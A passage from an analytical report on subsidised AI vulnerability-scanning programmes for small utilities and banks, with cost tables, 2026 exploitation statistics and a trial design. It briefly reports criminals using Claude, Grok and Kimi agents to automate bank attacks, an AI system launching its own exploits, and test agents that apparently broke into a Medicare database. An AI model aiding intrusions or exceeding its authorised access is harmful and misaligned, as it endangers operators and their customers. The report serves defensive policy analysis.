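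Ukraine's arrangement provides access through the Ministry of Digital Transformation, so hospitals and power companies do not each have to apply. A central team can learn to use the model once and then help many operators, which suits a country with few specialists. But a small operator benefits only if the team has time to help it, and the team will usually deal with an attack on a large power company first.

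Operators in other countries can more easily get help through suppliers, since several of OpenAI's partners work internationally. NCC Group and Sophos, for instance, are British, and Capgemini is French.

Smaller organisations can also use free public guidance. Anthropic recommends the basic controls published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity and detailed logs. These controls reduce the damage from many flaws, including undiscovered ones, so they are worth adopting even for an operator that never uses an AI scanner.

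### Dependence and unread lists

Critics see the subsidies as a sales strategy. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI's offer lowers the cost of defence but also installs the company's models in water treatment and regional banking. Once staff have learned the tools, switching is difficult. A government body that spends $10,000 a year at half price would pay $20,000 in 2029 if the normal price stays the same. The credits for frontline defenders may run out much sooner.

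OpenAI's help is still useful to small organisations, even though the company has an interest in gaining future customers. An organisation that uses its credits for a one-off search gets a lasting benefit, because the flaws it fixes stay fixed after the credits run out. If it uses them to monitor its network continuously, it will later have to pay for the monitoring or stop. Small organisations should therefore spend temporary credits on repairs and pay for continuous services from their regular budget. Getting the model through a supplier can also reduce dependence on one AI company. Cisco and Cloudflare, for example, work with both OpenAI and Anthropic and could switch between them, although their customers would then depend on Cisco or Cloudflare.

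The objection about staff is more serious. A rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers", The Next Web wrote, and many eligible organisations have nobody to read the scanner's output. In a 2024 survey of local governments' cybersecurity, 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security told StateScoop that a city or county office may have only one IT or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks. Axios wrote that many operators also lack people who know how to protect physical systems.

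OpenAI largely agrees that finding flaws isn't enough. In August it wrote that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization", so its programme includes training and hands-on help. Brian Calkin, the Center for Internet Security's technology chief, hopes the pilot will show how AI can help organisations focus on the most important risks. Weiss thinks subsidised access can bring essential protection to the hospitals that need it most.

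These replies are convincing where someone else checks the findings and helps with the repair, but much weaker where an organisation gets only credits. At the $1,200 a day assumed earlier, $50,000 would pay an outside expert for more than 40 days, which would help most small utilities far more than $50,000 of model use. OpenAI probably would never have given away $1 billion in cash, but governments and charities that want to add to its programme should pay for people rather than more credits.

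### A water utility's first 90 days

Suppose a town's water utility has one IT employee, who can spare one day a week, or 13 days in 90. The utility owns almost no code, so the employee should spend most of that time on protection that works whether or not anyone finds a new flaw.

| Weeks | Days of work | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | Disconnect controllers from the internet; apply for subsidised help and free scanning |
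| 3–6 | 4 | List the equipment, its software versions and the suppliers that can connect remotely |
| 7–8 | 2 | Close unused accounts and connections; require a second proof of identity for the rest |
| 9–10 | 2 | With the plant's operators, practise running it by hand and restoring computers from a backup |
| 11–13 | 3 | Have a provider check the firewall's settings with an AI tool, then fix the worst problems |

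The applications go in early because OpenAI promises no timeline, but the later steps don't require credits. If the utility joins the MS-ISAC pilot, the pilot's staff could help with the last step.

The employee should ask the provider for the five most important problems and instructions for fixing each. If the AI tool produced 60 findings and each took 15 minutes to assess, the full list would take 15 hours, or about two of the three remaining days. Somebody who knows the pumps also has to approve the changes, since a firewall rule that looks unnecessary may carry the signal that stops a tank from overflowing.

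The maker of the controllers is responsible for dealing with flaws in them. The employee can send the maker the list of versions and ask which ones still get security updates and whether it has used a recent AI model to search its code for flaws.

### A regional bank's first 90 days

A regional bank with a ten-person security team can do more, because it has some code of its own and people who can judge the results. It should apply for Daybreak credits, for which regional banks have priority, and start with a public product while it waits.

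Suppose the bank can free one member of the security team and one programmer for 13 weeks, which gives 130 working days in total. It has 20 repositories, five of which handle customer data. Setting up a ready-made harness and test copies takes 10 days, and threat models for those five repositories take three days each. Each search produces six new candidate findings, of which 60% are real. One person can check three candidates a day, and each repair takes two days, including tests. A search costs $470 on average, and all the other figures here are assumptions.

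The bank can search only the exposed repositories, twice each, or search those twice and the other 15 once.

| | Five repositories | All 20 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 10 | 25 |
| Model cost | $4,700 | $11,750 |
| Setup and threat models | 25 days | 25 days |
| Running the searches | 5 days | 10 days |
| Checking candidates | 20 days | 50 days |
| Days left for repairs | 80 | 45 |
| Real flaws found | 36 | 90 |
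| Flaws repaired within 90 days | 36 | 22 |

The wider search finds more than twice as many flaws but leads to fewer repairs, because the two employees spend much longer checking candidates. It also leaves the bank with a list of 68 known flaws to protect from thieves. The bank should therefore search the five exposed repositories first and leave the others until the next quarter.

Free credits would make little difference to this plan, because the narrower search costs $4,700 in model use, while the 130 days of work cost $156,000 at $1,200 a day. Even with free credits, the bank should not search everything at once.

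The rest of the security team has to keep up with ordinary updates. Most of the bank's important software probably belongs to its core processor, so one member of the team should also ask the processor what software it has searched for flaws, how quickly it fixes serious ones and when it tells customers about them. A regional bank has little bargaining power alone, but several banks that use the same processor could send it the same questions and share the answers through their industry's information-sharing centre.

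## Measuring whether attacks have been prevented

A prevented attack leaves no record, so the number of flaws fixed doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. When Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, nobody could tell which of them an attacker would otherwise have found. Rediscovery rates in older studies range from 0.87% to 21.9%, which would put the number between about 2 and about 59.

Counting patches is better than counting discoveries, but a patch prevents an attack only if somebody would have used the flaw and the target installed the patch before they did. Attacks can even increase when many flaws are found and patched, because attackers learn about flaws from patches.

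### Four better measures

| Measure | Who holds the data | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use fewer zero-days | Google, VulnCheck, CISA, software makers | Investigators may catch a larger or smaller share each year |
| Attackers' exploits fail because the flaw is already fixed | Security firms, cloud companies, police | Attackers also try old exploits that would have failed anyway |
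| Operators install patches sooner | Operators, companies that scan networks | Supervisors' deadlines and alarming news also speed up patching |
| Members suffer fewer break-ins than comparable non-members | Operators, insurers, regulators | Members differ from non-members and may notice more break-ins |

The second measure comes closest to direct evidence. Police and security firms sometimes obtain an attacker's private collection of exploits. Suppose one contains 40 exploits for flaws that were secret when the attacker acquired them, and four no longer work because an access programme found and fixed the same flaws. The programme has then taken away 10% of that attacker's zero-days. Anthropic's published hashes would help prove which flaws the company already knew about. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The collections that investigators obtain may also come from unusually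 careless groups.

The fourth measure matters most to operators but is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose 10% of large banks and 5% of small ones suffer a break-in each year, and all the large banks but none of the small ones join a programme. If membership cuts the large banks' rate to 8.5%, that is still 70% higher than the rate for non-members, so comparing the two groups would make an effective programme look harmful.

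### Exploited flaws in 2026

On 28 July, Garrity (2026) asked in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* whether Glasswing had lived up to expectations. He counted 495 flaws that became known in the first half of the year to have been used by attackers, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers therefore did not use the extra flaws as fast as researchers published them, at least at first.

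The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication, a rough guide to zero-days, fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in a later 26-week period. This is an improvement, but Glasswing existed for only 12 of those weeks, and evidence of an attack often emerges months later. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack also fell, from 120 days to 80, which leaves defenders less time.

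Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI (1.3%), which he considered close to the overall rate of 1.4%. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the overall rate divides all newly exploited flaws, including ones published years ago, by the number of flaws published in the half-year. The rate for new flaws alone must be lower, so attackers may be somewhat more interested in AI-found flaws than the comparison suggests. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in a later Google analysis, half of the flaws found with AI let an attacker run code remotely.

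Attackers had used one of the 126 published flaws that Garrity attributed to Anthropic's searches. At the overall rate of exploitation he would have expected about two, so the difference could easily be luck. It could also be that attackers had little interest in these flaws, in which case fixing them prevented few attacks, or that users installed the patches in time to prevent attacks. Garrity called the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest" and Anthropic's claims overhyped, but he expected access to advanced models to help defenders more than attackers.

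Later counts show a clear rise in known exploitation.

| Count | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws added to CISA's catalogue | 187 in 2023, 185 in 2024, 245 in 2025 | 324 by 27 November |
| Newly exploited flaws, by VulnCheck | About 450 in the second half of 2025 | 495 in the first half |
| Flaws published and exploited in the period, by Google | 127 in 2025 | 141 from January to August |
| Zero-days used in attacks, by Google | 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024, 90 in 2025 | No full-year figure yet |

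The figures for CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws come from heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (2026) and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). CISA had added 224 flaws by the same point in 2025, so the increase is 45%.

Most of that increase came late in the year. According to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*, CISA added an average of 24 flaws a month from January to March and 25 from April to June, just after Glasswing began. From September to November it added 39 a month, twice as many as in the same months of 2025. By then Mythos-class models were available to the public, with safeguards, and far more flaws were being published. The monthly figures cannot separate the effects of these two changes. They are also based on the date CISA listed each flaw, which may be long after the first attack, and about a third of the flaws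 added each year had been public for a year or more.

The number of exploited flaws depends heavily on who is counting. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* has 239, about half of VulnCheck's total. The EU's official list had 92 entries by the end of November, compared with 1,807 on CISA's, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*. An evaluation should therefore use the same list when comparing totals over time.

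Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had patches "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*). If that is right, installing patches faster would currently prevent more attacks than searching for more flaws.

An improvement will be hard to detect because the number of zero-days already varies widely from year to year. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025 and between 60 and 100 in each of the previous four years. If Google finds 70 for 2026, that will be 20 fewer than in 2025 but well within the range for years when no access programme existed. Several years of low counts would be more convincing.

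None of this shows that the programmes failed. Attackers' tools also improved in 2026, and exploitation might have risen further without early access.

### Two flaws that attackers used

The one exploited flaw in Garrity's count of Anthropic's findings was in Ghost, software for running websites and newsletters. The flaw let anyone read a site's database without logging in, and both Claude and Ghost's maintainers rated it critical. Ghost announced a patch on 16 February 2026, seven weeks before Glasswing began, so the discovery came from Anthropic's earlier research.

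From early May, attackers used the flaw against more than 700 sites that had not installed the patch, according to SecurityWeek. They stole the keys that control each site and altered its articles to trick visitors into running malicious software. One of the attackers' files had a creation date of 16 February, the day of the announcement. This suggests that they began work as soon as they learned of the flaw, although such dates are easy to fake.

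There is no public evidence that anyone used the Ghost flaw before the patch, so finding it protected the sites that updated and may have harmed those that did not. Their owners had about eleven weeks to install the patch, and a better search for flaws would not have helped them. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* also shows duplicated effort, since it lists a second report of the flaw that the company sent to Ghost's maintainers 79 days after the patch.

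In a case from May, Google detected an attacker with a zero-day exploit developed with AI, the first known example, according to Backlist's *Google reports first AI-developed zero-day exploit seen in the wild* (2026). Google said only that finding it early may have prevented a planned large-scale attack. Because an attack was planned, this is better evidence of prevention than any count of flaws, but Google credited its own detective work, not an access programme.

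### What attackers have done with AI

A criminal group called CyberCartel used AI agents to automate attacks on more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. The October article relies on research by the security firm Straiker, which got a copy of the group's database in September. The group used Claude, xAI's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi for different parts of the work. The Claude models were Anthropic's general Sonnet and Opus models, so restricting access to Mythos did not stop the group from using AI.

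Straiker's *CARLIY0S* describes a database of 4,493 records, mostly email addresses, account numbers and other personal or financial data. It also held passwords and more than 270 reports from May to September 2026 on weaknesses in victims' systems, some of them zero-days. If those zero-days are in software the banks wrote themselves, they are the kind of flaw that early access helps with most. The figure of 400 counts targets, which were not necessarily all victims. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, the group stole from over 400 institutions, which goes further than The Information's summary. Straiker sells protection against AI-driven attacks, which is another reason for caution.

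In South Korea, attackers stole data on about 68,000 people from seven financial firms over a few days around the start of October. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing security, and officials believe AI agents carried out at least part of the attacks, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, reports that the attackers targeted systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents, and probably tried passwords stolen elsewhere. Three of the banks together spent about $92 million on information security in the previous year.

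Dongguk University professor Hwang Suk-jin thought the damage stayed limited because the attackers never reached the banks' core systems (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). Better core software may therefore push attackers towards contractors instead of stopping them.

Attackers in India changed business records and approvals so that the normal payment process sent out the money. The national response team found that in one campaign AI had cut the time between break-in and theft from days to a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). India's cybercrime centre also blamed unpatched software and misconfigured servers.

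Attackers have also used AI outside finance. A suspected ransomware operator used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during break-ins at six organisations in June, including an Australian energy utility, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*.

| Case | Main way in | Would finding new flaws have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCartel, Latin America | Stolen passwords and keys, possibly some zero-days | Partly |
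| South Korean financial firms | Contractors' and employees' systems, probably with stolen passwords | Probably little |
| Indian payment fraud | Altered records and approvals, unpatched or misconfigured servers | Little, though a scan could catch bad settings |
| Attacks on Brazil's financial sector | Deceptive messages about jobs | No |
| Binance | A fake job interview and the company's own AI tool | Little |
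| AI system that wrote and launched its own exploits | Flaws that already had patches | No, but faster installation would |

*Hackers Use Claude and GPT-Powered Tools to Help Breach Government* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes the Brazilian case, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes the last one.

In most of these cases, attackers used stolen passwords, deceived staff, abused procedures or exploited old flaws. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, also found that AI mostly strengthened existing methods in the first half of the year. Public cases may understate the role of zero-days, because an attack through an unknown flaw is harder to notice and explain. Even so, a bank that joined an access programme but neglected its contractors' passwords would still be exposed to most of the AI-assisted attacks known so far.

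### A trial with random entry dates

An AI company could learn much more by admitting comparable applicants in random order. Suppose 900 regional banks and utilities qualify for a programme that can train 300 at a time. An outside body sorts them by industry and size, then draws lots within each category to decide who enters in January, April and July. Just before the April group enters, it compares the 300 members with the 600 organisations still waiting. Before the July group enters, it can compare 600 members with the remaining 300. Because the order is random, the groups should be similar in wealth, skill and appeal to attackers.

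The evaluators should measure exposure by running the same outside scan on every organisation, for instance to check which ones have left a serious flaw open to the internet for more than 30 days. They should not rely on members' own searches, because members who search harder find more problems. To count incidents, the evaluators need one definition of a break-in and confidential reports from every participant. They should separately record accidental intrusions by AI companies' test agents. Smalley reported one such case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare database.

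To estimate how many organisations the trial needs, let p₁ be the share with a bad outcome while waiting and p₂ the share among members. The number needed in each of two equal groups is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one by luck when none exists. The table is based on three assumptions: 5% of waiting organisations suffer a break-in, 30% of break-ins start with a software flaw (close to Verizon's figure), and membership prevents half of the break-ins that start this way.

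| Outcome | While waiting | Members | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw open for more than 30 days | 40% | 30% | 353 |
| Break-in through a software flaw | 1.5% | 0.75% | About 3,100 |
| Any break-in | 5% | 4.25% | About 12,300 |

Comparing 300 organisations with 600 is about as informative as comparing two groups of 400, so the trial is large enough to measure exposure but far too small to measure break-ins. A similar trial among Glasswing's roughly 200 members could not reliably measure even exposure. A trial among the roughly 2,000 organisations and workspaces in OpenAI's Daybreak could measure exposure, but measuring break-ins that exploit software flaws would require more than 6,000 participants. The number needed is probably even higher, because this estimate assumes that 5% of organisations are broken into within three months, which is a high rate, and because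 banks that share a supplier may all suffer from the same attack.

Evaluators should record every break-in, including those that don't involve software flaws. If break-ins through software flaws fall while those through stolen passwords rise, attackers may simply have changed methods. If members of the programme report fewer break-ins of every kind, including kinds the programme could hardly affect, they may just be reporting a smaller share of break-ins.

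Such a trial would miss some of the benefit. When a member gets a flaw in widely used software fixed, the organisations still waiting for access receive the patch too, which makes the groups more alike. Some of those waiting will also use public scanners, so the trial would measure what membership adds to tools anyone can buy.

Companies may object to making defenders wait for the sake of research. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, and delaying those for months would be hard to justify. Hands-on help is scarcer, and some organisations have to wait for it anyway. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC could allocate training and expert support by lottery while everyone keeps ordinary access to the model. An organisation under attack should get help at once, and the evaluators can leave it out of the comparison.
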